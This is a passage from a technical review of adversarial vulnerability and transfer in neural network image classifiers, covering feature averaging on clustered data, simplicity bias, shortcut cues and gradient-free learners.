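z ∝ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

If the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, subtracting z from a positive example never increases the input to the units that raise the output, and it increases the input to the units that lower it. The first part of the subtraction brings all the output-lowering units to the point of switching on, and the rest pushes the output from 1 to −1 or below. With m training examples divided fairly evenly between the classes, z must have a length of order √(d/m). For random points on a sphere, the theorem applies to at most about √d/log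 d examples, so the length is roughly d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 10 when d is 10,000, compared with 100 for the robust network.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on far more examples than the theorem covers, up to d^1.5 with d as large as 1,000. A change well below √d in size, made along a single direction, still flipped every example whose score was within 10% of the lowest. These made up at least 92% of the training examples. Making the network 80 times wider had almost no effect on the size of the change needed.

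The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks had nothing to learn beyond the training points themselves. The harmful direction is the signed sum of one particular training set, so two networks trained on separate sets of random points would have harmful directions nearly at right angles to each other. The theorem therefore does not fully explain transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues found even between networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

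### From training points to clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, closed this gap by replacing single points with clusters. Their data consist of k clusters whose centres μ₁, …, μ_k have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. Each cluster belongs to one class, and each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise. The training set must be large enough to include every cluster, and it can be much larger than d.

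Networks that satisfy the KKT conditions on such clustered data classify new examples correctly, so they have not just memorized the training set. But a perturbation along the signed sum of the cluster centres, with a length of order √(d/k), changes the predicted class of nearly all new examples. A network with one unit per cluster would withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8. The harmful direction does not depend on which examples were in the training set, so two networks trained on separate samples share it.

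If the clusters are tight, the simple rule of copying the nearest training example's label is accurate and withstands changes of order √d. Frei and colleagues attribute the trained network's fragility to its resemblance to a linear classifier. A linear classifier whose weights are the signed sum of the centres can also separate these classes, but it responds to movement along all k centres at once, whereas the robust network responds only to movement along the centre nearest to the input. They proved that the trained networks, although not linear, are also sensitive in all k directions. This result is close to Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier proposal that networks resemble the linear classifier for their training set, but it comes with a proof for one kind of data.

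The results of both papers hold for any width and any starting weights, but only in the limit of endless training, which gradient descent can approach very slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, at 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only as 1/ln t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Slow convergence delays robustness in this example. In the settings of Vardi and Frei, it means that a network trained for an ordinary length of time may not yet resemble the one in the theorem. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate until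 the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

### How hidden units come to average the clusters

Li and colleagues avoided the limit by following gradient descent step by step for a finite time. Their cluster centres have length √d and are exactly at right angles to each other, and the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its output weights are fixed, half positive and half negative, and the other weights start very small.

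The paper proves that every unit with a positive output weight ends up with input weights close to

w ≈ λ × (sum of μⱼ/d over all clusters j in the positive class)

where λ is a positive number that all the units share. The units with negative output weights average the negative clusters in the same way. Since all the units on one side are copies of one another, the whole network behaves like one with two units, however many it has. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured this outcome and observed it in simulations.

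The averaging occurs partly because, after the first step, every positive example activates every unit with a positive output weight, so no unit can specialize in one cluster. The examples also continue to affect the weights nearly equally, because under the logistic loss an example with a low score produces a larger update, and a cluster that falls behind soon catches up. Every cluster in the class therefore contributes about equally to every unit.

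### How small a change is enough

The size of the harmful change follows from a short calculation. Write S₊ for the sum of the positive centres and S₋ for the sum of the negative ones. Apart from a constant factor, the averaging network computes

f(x) = ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x)

Take an input at the centre of a positive cluster. Because the centres are at right angles and have length √d, S₊·x is d and S₋·x is 0, so the output is d. Now move the input a distance δ in the direction of S₋ − S₊. This direction is a signed sum of k vectors at right angles, each of length √d, so it has length √(kd). The output falls by δ√(kd), and it reaches zero when

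δ = d/√(kd) = √(d/k)

No rule can withstand perturbations larger than about half the distance between two centres of opposite classes. That distance is √(2d), so the limit is about √(d/2). A rule that picks the nearest centre comes close to this limit.

With d = 10,000 and k = 100, an attack of size 10 is enough to fool the averaging network, while the nearest-centre rule withstands attacks up to a size of about 71. Each centre has length 100, and the attack of size 10 moves the input by only 1 along each of the 100 centre directions. The input keeps 99% of its own cluster's feature and gains 1% of each feature from the opposite class, so the nearest-centre rule still classifies it correctly. The averaging network adds up all 100 small shifts, and together they cancel the signal for the correct class. The random noise in each input has a length of about 100, ten times that of the attack,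 but it does little harm because only about 1 unit of it falls along the harmful direction.

These numbers only illustrate the formula, because Li and colleagues assume in their theorem that d is at least of order k^10, which would be 10^20 for 100 clusters. They describe their choices as convenient for the calculation and not necessarily the tightest possible.

### Which networks share the weakness

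The direction S₋ − S₊ depends only on the cluster centres and their classes, so an attacker could compute it from the data without seeing any network. The three theorems differ in how far they establish that separate networks share such a direction.

| Result | Harmful direction | Networks that share it | Status of the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vardi and colleagues | signed sum of the training examples | those trained on the same examples | proved, and linked to transfer in the paper |
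| Frei and colleagues | signed sum of the cluster centres | those trained on any large enough samples from the same clusters | proved, and linked to transfer in the paper |
| Li and colleagues | signed sum of the cluster centres | those trained on any large enough samples from the same clusters | follows from the formula for the weights |

Li and colleagues prove that the trained network is fragile and give the direction of the attack, but they do not state a theorem about transfer. Transfer follows almost directly from their result, because if two networks both have weights close to the class averages, the same change to an input fools both, whatever their widths and random starting weights.

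In all three cases the direction is shared only up to its sign, since positive examples have to move one way and negative examples the other. Adding the same change to every input would flip only one of the two classes, as it does for the linear coordinate in LMS-5. These results therefore cover a weaker kind of universal perturbation than the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found.

The theory also predicts more transfer than researchers observe. Attacks should transfer almost completely between networks trained on different halves of a dataset, provided that each half contains every cluster, but Szegedy and colleagues found only partial transfer. An attack made for all images should also transfer about as well as one made for a single image, but Park and colleagues found that attacks made for single images transferred better. Averaging in this pure form can therefore be at most part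 of what happens in image classifiers. Li and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question, because they measure fragility and the direction of the weights but not transfer.

### One feature or all of them

Shah and colleagues' networks relied on one feature, while the networks trained on clusters use every feature and are still fragile. The number of features used differs mainly because of the data. Any one feature in LMS-5 is enough to classify every example, but each example in the clustered data contains only one of the k features. A network that ignored a cluster's feature would have no basis for classifying the examples in that cluster, so it has to use every feature.

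In both settings, gradient descent from small starting weights first follows the average of y·x over the training examples. In LMS-5 this average points along the linear coordinate. In the clustered data it equals (S₊ − S₋)/k, which is the harmful direction with its sign reversed. Each network ends up with a nearly flat boundary across this average, which may contain one feature or many, depending on the data.

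Li and colleagues call feature averaging a form of simplicity bias because the network learns a linear combination of the centres. This fits Shah and colleagues' definition, which measures simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. A single flat boundary separates the averages, whereas the nearest-centre rule may have to compare each of 50 positive centres with each of 50 negative ones, which allows up to 2,500 pieces. However, the averaging network is more complex than the nearest-centre rule under Arpit and colleagues' sensitivity measure, because more of its inputs have an adversarial example nearby. Both accounts therefore describe simplicity bias under Shah and colleagues' definition, but may not under others.

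The two explanations still imply different remedies. Making networks use more features should help if they are fragile because they neglect features, but it makes them more fragile if the cause is blending, since √(d/k) shrinks as k grows. In that case, the network would have to keep the features separate.

The averaged direction is also a useful, non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. However, it combines only robust features, which a learner does not have to combine, and using it does not improve accuracy, whereas using the brittle coordinate in their Gaussian example did. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analysed a case closer to Ilyas and colleagues' example, in which the data contain brittle features from the start. The robust features in these data are strong but appear in few parts of an image, while the brittle ones are weak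 but appear in most parts. Standard training mainly learned the brittle features.

### Changing the activation function

If blending causes the fragility, then stopping the blending should remove it without any change to the data. Min and Vidal tried to do this with a new activation function, which they call pReLU. For an input x of length 1, a hidden unit with weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x) × cos(x, w)^(p−1)

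This is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. A larger p makes the unit respond weakly to any input that isn't well aligned with its weights.

Replacing ReLU with pReLU matters most at the start of training, when the weights are still small and mainly rotate. An ordinary ReLU unit turns towards the equally weighted sum of all the examples that activate it, which leads it to the class average. With pReLU, each example counts in proportion to cos^(p−1) of its angle with the unit's weights. If a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one cluster centre and 0.3 with another, the two centres pull equally hard under ReLU. With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, so the nearer centre pulls four times as hard, and this ratio grows as the unit turns towards it.

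In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, a network whose units had p = 1 learned only the two class averages, while one with p = 3 learned all ten centres and was much more robust. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, later proved that when p is greater than 2, gradient descent with infinitely small steps comes close to the greatest robustness possible for any classifier on such data. That limit is 71 in the units of the worked example. The proof uses a squared-error loss and small starting weights.

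The later paper also tested whether other changes would work as well. On data with 20 clusters, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all still fragile. The fragility is therefore not limited to ReLU or to networks with a single hidden layer, and replacing ReLU with another activation function does not necessarily remove it.

Min and Vidal tested the idea on images by training networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each digit serves as a cluster, and different digits have little or negative correlation once the average image is subtracted. Robustness to attacks limited by the maximum norm rose with p, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly. They found similar gains on photographs from Caltech256, using features from a pretrained network and grouping the 256 classes arbitrarily into ten.

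The MNIST result supports the account less directly than the simulation does. The pReLU units did not learn individual digits, although the hidden layer's activity was spread over more directions than in the ReLU network. pReLU also improved robustness when the task was to name the digit. The theory gives no reason to expect a gain there, because the labels already separate the digits. pReLU may therefore help in some way other than preventing the network from blending digits.

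### Finer labels

Li and colleagues kept the activation function but changed the labels. They trained a network to identify each example's cluster, then added up its probabilities separately for the positive and negative clusters to get a two-class answer. They proved that each hidden unit then aligns with a single centre and that the two-class answer withstands changes of size up to √d/10. In the worked example this guaranteed size is 10, the same as for the averaging network, so the proof guarantees an advantage only when there are more than 100 clusters. However, the network it describes is close to the nearest-centre rule and should withstand considerably larger changes than the proof guarantees.

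Cluster labels alone do not guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues constructed another network that classifies every cluster correctly, with a loss near zero, but mixes the class average into every unit and is as fragile as the averaging network. Gradient descent tends to find the robust solution with cluster labels and the fragile one with class labels, so its bias can help or harm robustness depending on the task.

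They tested the remedy on MNIST, with the digits grouped into even and odd, and on CIFAR-10, with the first five classes merged into one and the last five into another. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet-18 on the two merged labels and one on the original ten, then evaluated both on the two-class task. The networks trained on ten labels kept higher accuracy as the attacks grew, under both the Euclidean and the maximum norm.

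Li and colleagues tested for the averaging directly in a separate experiment. They replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small network that has one hidden layer, and trained only the new part. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the weights for each label lined up about equally with all five of its classes. With ten labels, each group of units lined up mainly with one class. This is good evidence that blending can happen in the final layers of an image classifier. It provides little evidence about earlier layers, which had already learned to separate the ten classes.

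Ten labels give a network more information about each image than two do, and that extra information, rather than averaging, could explain the gain in robustness. Training on ten arbitrary subgroups with no link to the visible classes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

As a further check, Li and colleagues tried adversarial training on the clustered data. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the formulas give a limit of about 18 for the averaging network and about 39 for the best possible network. Adversarial training produced the most robust network when the attacks had size 40. That network's units partly separated the clusters, but less cleanly than those trained with finer labels, and it was slightly less robust than the finer-label network. Robustness and the separation of features therefore went together even when the labels stayed coarse.

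### How far the theory reaches

All the theorems in this section assume networks with one hidden layer and clusters that are orthogonal or nearly so. Li and colleagues relaxed the orthogonality condition in simulations, but only up to a cosine of 0.009 between cluster centres. Photographs of cats and dogs are far from orthogonal as lists of pixels, but the condition is more plausible for the internal features of a trained network. Li and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images roughly satisfied it after CLIP had processed them, so the theory may apply better to the last layers of a classifier than to the whole network.

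In their simulations, averaging also depended on small starting weights and a small learning rate. Training on 50 times as many examples did not prevent it. The result of Frei and colleagues requires very long training but has no such conditions on the starting weights, so a network can be fragile in the same direction even if its units are not clean averages. Both kinds of result also assume few enough clusters that a linear classifier can separate the classes, although Frei and colleagues conjecture that theirs holds for many more clusters.

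The fragility of ordinary ten-class networks is the harder problem for the theory. In the simplest reading of the theory, a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels already has the finer labels it needs, yet the ordinary ten-class network of Ilyas and colleagues was easy to fool. Even blending ten features would not explain much fragility. With k clusters, the best rule withstands changes √(k/2) times larger than the averaging network does, which is only about 2.2 times larger for ten clusters.

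Averaging can explain real adversarial examples only if networks blend much smaller features within each class. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks do this, combining many local, meaningful features, each robust by itself, into one fragile feature. They cite earlier work in which training with labels for the parts of objects made image classifiers more robust. That result fits the conjecture but does not show that networks trained without such labels average the parts.

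## Do the data or the learner decide which feature is simplest?

Whether a feature is simple depends on the learner. For example, Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to their synthetic data. Before the rotation, the linear feature is a single input coordinate, so a decision tree, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time, can use it with one split. After the rotation, the feature is a mixture of 50 coordinates and the tree needs many splits, even though the data contain the same information. The rotation makes no difference on average to a fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian random weights.

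An experiment can only reveal the influence of what it varies. If all the networks in a study learn from the same photographs, the photographs cannot explain why two of the networks differ. If all the learners are neural networks trained by gradient descent, the study cannot show that gradient descent is irrelevant, however strongly the results depend on the data. Ilyas and colleagues mostly changed the images and found that the images matter, which is compatible with Min and Vidal's finding, from changing the activation function, that the learner matters.

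### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions of the three accounts in their strongest forms. Their proponents hold milder versions.

| Comparison | Brittle features in the data | Preference for the simplest feature | Blending by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different neural networks | they share a weakness | they share it if they rank features alike | they share it if they blend alike |
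| Same data, a learner without gradient descent | it shares the weakness | it shares the weakness only if it has the same preference | it does not, unless it blends for another reason |
| Same learner, different data | the shared weakness changes with the brittle features | networks agree only where one feature is clearly simplest | the shared direction follows the cluster centres |

Comparing different neural networks on the same data is easy but does little to distinguish the three accounts, which all predict that the networks will agree. Testing learners that do not use gradient descent would distinguish them better, but there is much less evidence about those learners. Two results on synthetic data show how much the data matter when the learner is fixed. Networks agreed on a feature in LMS-5 but not in MS-5, and Stevinson and colleagues raised transfer from 5% to 98% by changing only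 the correlations in the data.

### Which cue networks choose

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which two features, such as shape and colour, each predicted the label perfectly. They used AlexNet and ResNet-50, two image classifiers of very different depth, and tested how well a linear classifier could decode each feature from the upper layers. Both networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. In some cases the less favoured feature was harder to decode than before training.

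The ranking was the same in networks with random weights, where colour was the easiest feature to read and texture the hardest. This suggests defining a feature as simple if it is easy to read from an untrained network. The definition is not circular, because researchers can measure simplicity before training starts. It is also relative to the learner, because it depends on what the untrained layers do to the image.

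A second experiment paired an easy feature with a harder but more accurate one. Half of each input's 32 bits carried the easy feature, which had a linear relation to the label, and the other half carried the harder feature, which had no linear relation to it. A five-layer network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the harder one. However, the network had only 256 training examples, and later work found that such preferences can change with more data.

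Hermann and Lampinen also measured whether separately trained networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. The correlation between two networks averaged 0.62 when both had learned to name shapes and 0.41 when both had learned to name textures, which was the harder task. The networks trained on the easier task were therefore more alike, as the simplicity account requires. But the correlation between two untrained networks was also 0.62, so training may have preserved the similarity between the shape-trained networks rather than created it.

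*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The images showed simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. During training these four cues always changed together, so any one of them was enough to identify the three classes. In the test images the cues varied independently. A network that used only colour would score 100% when the labels followed colour and 33% when they followed any other cue.

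All three networks scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used only colour, while the ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was stable over ten random starts, and scale became the dominant cue when colour was unavailable. On photographs of faces, all three networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. None of these cues fully explained their accuracy, so the networks probably also used unlabelled cues.

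Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by description length. They looked for the smallest version of the ResNet that could learn each cue, and found that colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation took more than 273,000. They then cite a result of Valle Pérez and colleagues, who argued that the probability of drawing a function f by choosing weights at random is at most about

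2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's description length and a and b are constants. If a is 1, making a rule 10 bits shorter raises this ceiling about a thousandfold. Colour rules should then fill much more of the space of possible weights than orientation rules do. To test this, the researchers started training near a network that used one cue and measured how far away they could start before the final network switched to another. Colour had the largest such region and orientation the smallest, although shape and scale changed places compared with the ranking of preferences.

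They conclude that the ranking depends on the cues and not on the architecture, which is true of the architectures they compared. But all three learners were neural networks trained by gradient descent, and the researchers also used a neural network to measure the complexity of each cue. Their result shows that these learners share a standard of simplicity, which may not be a property of the images themselves.

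### Networks that disagree about the same data

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found networks that treat the same data differently. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how often it matches the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. Each of their inputs combined two features:

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂

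Here z₁ and z₂ are the values of the features, w₁ and w₂ are random directions in 100 dimensions, and a₁ and a₂ set the features' scales. They measured how much more each trained model relied on the larger-scale feature than a statistically optimal classifier would.

Models without a non-linear activation function were nearly unbiased. Models with ReLU or tanh units relied too much on the larger feature, and deeper networks did so more. When that feature was 64 times larger than the other, networks relied on it too much even though it matched the label less often (85% of the time, compared with 90%). The linear and non-linear models had the same data, so the difference in bias between them must come from the learner.

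A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a rule for the direction of the bias. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the distances of the class averages from zero on the two features, in standard deviations, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the first feature when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Suppose μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 1.5, giving predictivities of 84% and 93%. If the features have scales of 2 and 1, the products of μ and scale are 2 and 1.5, so the network favours the less predictive feature. Linear networks have no such bias in this analysis. The calculation replaces the ReLU network with an approximation, and the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

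Hermann and colleagues also kept the learner fixed and changed the images. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify pictures containing a circle and a square, whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied more on whichever object covered more pixels, even when that object's colour predicted the label less accurately. In photographs of water birds and land birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird. The dataset therefore affects which feature a network uses through more than how accurately each feature predicts the label.

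But availability is not easy to measure separately from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose as its correlation with the label increased. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned late, after another shortcut had already affected the result. A measured difference in availability between two features can therefore partly reflect a difference in predictivity, which the term was meant to exclude.

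### Which images networks learn first

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) varied both the learner and the data in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained many networks on the same images and recorded which images each network classified correctly after every pass through the data. An image's accessibility score is the fraction of correct classifications across all networks and passes, so images that networks learn early score high. The table gives the correlation between different learners' scores.

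| Learners compared | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| two groups of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| small VGG and AdaBoost on pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| small VGG and AdaBoost on features from a pretrained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

Different neural networks learned the images in nearly the same order. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then went on to others. Networks trained on separate parts of a dataset also learned the shared test images in almost the same order. AdaBoost, which here added linear classifiers one at a time, each concentrating on the examples misclassified so far, learned the images in a different order.

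The low correlations count against the idea that the images alone fix the order. AdaBoost's low accuracy might explain the 0.35 correlation, because it classified raw pixels much less accurately than the networks did. Low accuracy cannot explain the 0.05 correlation, because AdaBoost was far more accurate with the pretrained features. However, those features changed AdaBoost's input, so that comparison does not hold the data quite constant.

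Hacohen and colleagues then looked for data that neural networks learn in different orders. Networks with the same architecture did so on striped patches from twelve overlapping classes, which differed in orientation and colour. Their progress looked independent on points from two heavily overlapping Gaussian distributions. The shared order also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels of real photographs. Neither training a neural network nor using natural images is therefore enough to produce a shared order.

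Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, repeated the work with a stricter measure. They divided the number of images that all five networks classified correctly by the number that at least one did. If the networks were each 60% accurate and made independent errors, this ratio would be only about 8%. They found clear agreement on CIFAR-10 across four architectures, and agreement was related to image properties such as the number of distinct regions and the strength of edges.

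They also found agreement with random labels, contradicting the earlier study. The two experiments used different images, networks and measures, and it is unclear which difference explains the contradiction. Pliushch and colleagues take their results as evidence that the dataset, rather than the model, causes the agreement. But they compared only neural networks, so their evidence does not explain the AdaBoost result.

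If two networks learn examples in the same order, that is only indirect evidence that they use the same features. Both could learn to classify a photograph of a swan equally early, one from the bird's colour and the other from the water around it. An attack on the colour would then fool only the first.

### Simplicity without gradient descent

If architecture alone makes simple rules common, training methods other than gradient descent should find them too. Networks with random weights offer a way to test that premise. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* proved in 2018 that untrained deep networks tend to compute functions whose output stays the same under large changes to the input. It also notes that such functions are simple by several other measures, although not every simple function is likely to appear. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Paren summarizes,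 argue that neural networks have a strong built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions.

But not all architectures have this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) found that it depends on components such as ReLU units, layer normalization and residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass it). With other components, they could build networks that, with random weights, tended to compute functions of any chosen complexity. Standard image classifiers may therefore agree because they have components in common.

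A stricter test is to fit the training data without gradients. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tried several ways of doing this. The simplest, "guess and check", draws all the weights at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. Its chance of finding a given solution depends only on how often that solution occurs among the random draws. With few training examples, the gradient-free methods were about as accurate on new data as SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had reported a related result for a larger network, which generalized far better than a linear model under all 11 gradient methods and both non-gradient methods tried.

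Guess and check, which samples random networks until one fits the training data, quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network chose between two labels by a coin flip for each example, it would fit ten examples about once in a thousand tries and 30 examples about once in a billion. Real random networks do better because simple labellings are more common, but the evidence from this method still comes mostly from small training sets.

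Later studies disagree about how far the result extends. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that in Peleg and Hein (2024), networks found by guess and check generalized worse than those trained with SGD. In its own experiments, covering three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of SGD generally shrank as the training set grew. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky studied a simplified model whose layers are matrices, and proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the layers get wider and better as layers are added. Gradient descent therefore improves on guess and check in some networks, by an amount that depends on their width and depth.

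These studies don't measure which features a network uses, which is important for understanding adversarial weaknesses. They compare accuracy on new examples, which is the same for any feature that predicts the label perfectly. On LMS-5, for example, a network would have perfect accuracy whether it used the linear coordinate or a slab. Researchers could test for a preference directly on a small version of that dataset, with one coordinate of each kind and perhaps ten training examples, by collecting networks through guess and check and counting how many relied on each coordinate. A strong preference for the linear one would show that gradient descent isn't needed to produce the bias.

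### Attacks on classifiers with hand-designed features

Transfer to a learner that does not use gradient descent would be more direct evidence. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples for VGG16, a neural network, from CIFAR-10 images. They tested these on classifiers that received hand-designed features instead of pixels, namely a histogram of edge directions for each small part of the image.

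The targets included a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the majority label of the three most similar training images. Neither uses gradient descent. Across all the classical classifiers and settings, a single-step attack that changed each pixel by 4/255 reduced accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value. The same attack reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another neural network, by about 14%. Hsain and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems.

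The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the researchers appear to have attacked the same images they trained the classifiers on. A classifier can memorize its training images, and any disturbance to them may remove the benefit of memorization. The table compares the accuracies for one setting of the edge histograms with the accuracy on unaltered images held out from training.

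| Classifier | Held-out images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | Training images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest neighbour | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| support vector machine, curved boundary | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| support vector machine, straight boundary | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |

For the first three classifiers, the attack brought accuracy close to what they achieve on new images with no attack. Much of their apparent vulnerability could therefore come from losing the advantage of having memorized the training images. This is especially likely for the nearest-neighbour classifier, because each unaltered training image is its own nearest neighbour and so contributes one correct vote. Only the classifier with a straight boundary had little of that advantage to lose. Its accuracy still fell by about a third, but it was also the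 only one the researchers trained with SGD.

The study also does not report a test with random noise of the same size, a control that Szegedy and colleagues included in the first transfer experiments. This matters because a ten-step attack did more damage than the single-step attack to VGG16, but less to every classifier that used edge histograms. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the ten-step attack exploits details specific to VGG16. Another explanation may be that the single-step attack disturbs edges more, because it changes nearly every pixel by the full amount.

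A cleaner version of this test could still be informative. If attacks on held-out images transferred to a decision tree much better than random noise did, a target would not need gradient descent to share the weakness. That would count against blending by gradient descent as a necessary cause. It would not rule out a preference for simple features, because a decision tree has its own. Gradient descent could also still matter in the attacked network, because that network would determine the direction of the change.

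### How more data changes the chosen feature

With the learner fixed, the size of the dataset can be enough to change which feature it uses. Marty and colleagues tested their compression theory with a small fully connected network that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The total number of bits needed to describe N labels with a given rule is

L + N·ℓ

where L is the length of the rule and ℓ is the average number of bits needed to record a label once the rule has made its prediction. A complex rule with length L₂ and cost ℓ₂ becomes the better choice than a simple one when

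N > (L₂ − L₁)/(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

In one experiment, a digit's shape determined its label perfectly, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. Recording each label then takes about 0.81 bits with the colour rule and none with the shape rule. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. The network did rely on colour when it had few examples and on shape when it had many.

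In another experiment, more data led the network away from the digit. Marty and colleagues gave 15% of the images the wrong label for their shape, and reversed the colour code in half of them. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 100 patterns that indicated which colour code applied, so a network that memorized all the patterns could predict even the altered labels. The network used the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, and switched to the patterns with more data. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

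The prediction depends on the learner as well as the data, so its success isn't evidence that the data alone decide. The researchers estimated a rule's length by training the same kind of network on data in which only one feature was informative, and adding up its extra prediction errors until it had learned the feature. A rule is "short" if this network learns it from few examples. The researchers say that the length depends on the learner, which may have prior knowledge that makes some rules easier to learn. The high correlation shows that a network's choice between features follows from how quickly it learns each one alone. The lengths could differ for another architecture, which could then switch between features at different points.

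This way of measuring length may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues kept using a noisy linear coordinate, even though a written-out slab rule takes fewer bits than the roughly 4,000 needed to record the ambiguous labels. An untrained network loses about one bit per example while it is guessing. If it needed well over 4,000 examples to learn a 7-slab, the slab rule would be longer by this measure and the linear coordinate would be the better choice.

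The theory also predicts that two identical networks may rely on different features if one learns from 500 images and the other from 50,000 of the same kind. If they do, attacks should transfer poorly between them. Marty and colleagues did not test attacks. They note that networks switch features gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch, so some transfer should remain near the switching point.

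### When more data affects two learners differently

Paren varied both the learner and the amount of data, using the parity features described earlier. A parity of more bits is harder to learn. With 8,000 training examples, both the fully connected network and the transformer reliably learned a parity hidden in 16 bits. With ten times as many examples, the fully connected network learned one hidden in 22 bits, as the compression theory would predict, but the transformer did worse than it had with less data when the number of training steps stayed the same.

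The table gives the transformer's accuracy for a parity in 18 bits, where guessing would give 50%. In the columns for scaled training, the number of steps grew with the dataset, so the network trained on each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | Fixed steps: training accuracy | Fixed steps: test accuracy | Scaled steps: training accuracy | Scaled steps: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
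| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and a fixed number of steps, the transformer memorized the training set and learned almost nothing that generalized. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in that many steps, but it solved the task completely when trained for longer. The 80,000 examples contained enough information in both runs, so whether the transformer could learn the feature depended on the length of training, which the compression theory leaves out.

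Paren trained both architectures on data with two parity features that differed in accuracy and difficulty. With at least 80,000 examples, both learned to use the more accurate feature in every case, as long as the transformer was trained for longer on larger datasets. The preference for an easy feature that Hermann and Lampinen saw with 256 examples therefore need not persist with more data.

A harder test combined one perfectly accurate feature with five easy ones that each matched the label 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures usually failed to learn the accurate feature if it had ten bits or more. With unlimited new examples and the same number of steps, the fully connected network improved throughout, while the transformer often did worse. The effect of the data therefore depended on the learner, whether or not architecture is the reason, since the same change moved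 one learner towards the complex feature and often moved the other away from it.

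## Are the simplest features the brittle ones?

Relying on the same feature gives separately trained networks a shared adversarial weakness only if a small change to the input can reverse that feature. Simplicity bias can therefore explain the shared weakness only if simplicity is somehow linked to brittleness. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features, whose link with the label can break when conditions change, tend to be simple. They attribute adversarial weakness to the margin a network gives up by using only one feature, and do not argue that simple features are inherently brittle.

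### The simple feature in the synthetic data

In LMS-5, the simple feature is harder to reverse than the complex ones. The gap between opposite classes is 0.2 on every coordinate, so the closest examples are 0.1 from the boundary whether a network uses the linear coordinate or a 5-slab. But a 5-slab has four boundaries, so no example is more than 0.34 from the nearest one, while examples on the linear coordinate can be as far as 1 from the boundary. An attacker who can move each example by 0.22 would flip about 94% of predictions if the network used one 5-slab, but only about 13% if it used the linear coordinate.

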